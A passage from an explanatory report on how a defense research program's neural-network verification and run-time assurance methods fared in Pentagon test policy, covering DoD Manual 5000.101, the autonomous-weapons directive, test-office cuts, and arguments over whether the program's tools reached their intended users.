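Several of the manual's provisions could still help bring the program's methods into use. Program managers must make sure that testers can get the trained models they need, and test organizations are to help shape contracts that give them access to a network's architecture and trained parameters, which a verifier requires. A government laboratory with such a contract could run NNV itself, even if the supplier did not know of the tool.

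Testers must also consider whether compressing a model for different hardware affects its performance, and develop a rationale for the system's performance across its whole operating range. A proof could support either task. The rationale resembles an assurance case, although the manual does not require that form.

For systems already in service, the manual requires test organizations to support monitoring that can raise an alert, disengage a system, or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. This is the manual's closest provision to run-time assurance, but it is much weaker than the requirement in ASTM's standard. An earlier version may have the same fault as the current one, and the manual does not require anyone to show that the monitor is more trustworthy than the network it checks.

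The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because the Department of Defense considered its test procedures for them immature. It would therefore cover a network like TaxiNet, but not Boeing's collision-avoidance network. This gap is large because reinforcement learning is a common way to train networks that steer vehicles.

#### The weapons directive and the guidebooks

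The current version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from January 2023. It calls for rigorous verification and validation and for realistic testing, but does not prescribe methods. Either formal verification or a conventional test campaign could help a weapons program meet the directive. Test plans under DoD Manual 5000.101 must satisfy the directive wherever it applies.

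The Department of Defense published two guidebooks on developmental testing in 2025. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) came out in February. The second, issued in September, covers autonomous systems and discusses the weapons directive among the policies testers must follow (Department of Defense, 2025). Guidebooks can recommend formal verification or run-time assurance but cannot require either. The binding document for developmental testing had not yet been issued when CSIAC presented the policy in 2025.

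The department has since issued at least one binding manual on developmental testing. As Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports, it appeared in March 2026 and deals with cybersecurity. (The department began using the name Department of War in 2025.)

Changes to the test offices may matter more than new documents. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Someone has to judge whether a proof covers the right property and whether its model matches the vehicle, and a smaller office has fewer people to do that. In November 2025, Hegseth announced an overhaul of acquisition that put speed of delivery first. This could help the program's tools, since a verifier can check a retrained network overnight if the network is small enough, while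 a new series of physical trials may take months.

### Did the program reach its users?

The argument for the program is that it built the field of neural network verification. Few tools for verifying networks existed in 2017. In 2026, thirteen entered a yearly competition that DARPA counts among the program's results. When regulators began to write rules for machine learning, they could draw on tools, case studies and engineers that had not been available a few years earlier.

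The slow pace of rule-making also supports this view. The SAE and EUROCAE committee has worked for seven years on a first edition with a narrow scope. Methods from a research program that was due to end in 2022 were unlikely to appear in weapons contracts by 2026.

The program's effect on the field's growth is harder to determine. Reluplex appeared before the program was announced, and civilian and foreign funders paid for much of Marabou's later development. Interest in neural networks was rising generally, so some of these tools would have existed anyway. The program's most distinctive contribution was probably bringing tool developers together with companies that had vehicles, which university researchers could not easily have arranged themselves.

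The case against the program is that its results didn't reach the people who were supposed to use them. In January 2021, Greg Zacharias, chief scientist of the operational test office, spoke on a panel with Neema and complained that the Pentagon lacked methods, tools and experienced staff for testing autonomous systems, according to slides from ARLIS. Neema then presented the program, which was developing such tools. Almost four years later, Zacharias's office issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which names neither of the program's main methods.

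One likely reason is that operational testers and the program's verifiers were working on different questions. Testers have to decide whether a complete system, including its crew, can do its job in combat. Verifiers typically show that a small network gives a certain kind of output for a certain range of inputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a proven property of a model offers practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system. Vanderbilt's Taylor Johnson, who works in the field, is one of the paper's fourteen coauthors.

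Zacharias also objected that a real-time monitoring system itself needs testing, which gives the program office another component to evaluate. An office with a tight schedule might leave the monitor out unless a contract requires it.

The Pentagon may have less reason to demand proofs for uncrewed vehicles than civil regulators have for airliners. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the department adapt its test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because the failure of an uncrewed system poses a different risk to human life than that of a crewed one. If drones are cheap and fly far from people, their owner may prefer losing a few in testing to paying for months of verification. This argument is much weaker for vehicles that carry weapons or operate near troops.

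Technology has also moved away from the networks that the tools handle best. Developers increasingly want to use foundation models, large models trained on broad data for many tasks, including models that interpret both images and language. Zheng and colleagues write that formal verification scales very poorly when applied directly to such models. They propose using a foundation model to help describe the scene or suggest a plan, while separate software that engineers can analyze makes the final decisions. They also call for run-time assurance around the learned controller.

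This is close to the architecture that Collins put around Boeing's networks. A monitor that predicts where an aircraft will go does not depend on the size of the network that chose the path, so it can still work when the network is too large to verify. Run-time assurance therefore looks like the more likely of the program's two main methods to reach defense users. It already has a civil standard, fits the Pentagon's demand for safer modes, and does not require the government to understand the network.

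Some of the program's work may have been adopted without any public record. A contractor could be running NNV on a drone's network today, for example. Companies seldom publish how they check proprietary products, classified programs cannot, and details of new weapons' approval rarely become public. Contract requirements are easier to find because the Pentagon publishes many of its unclassified requests for bids. Systematically searching these requests for formal verification and run-time assurance would test the program's influence better than counting downloads or papers, though it would miss classified work and tools that contractors use by choice.
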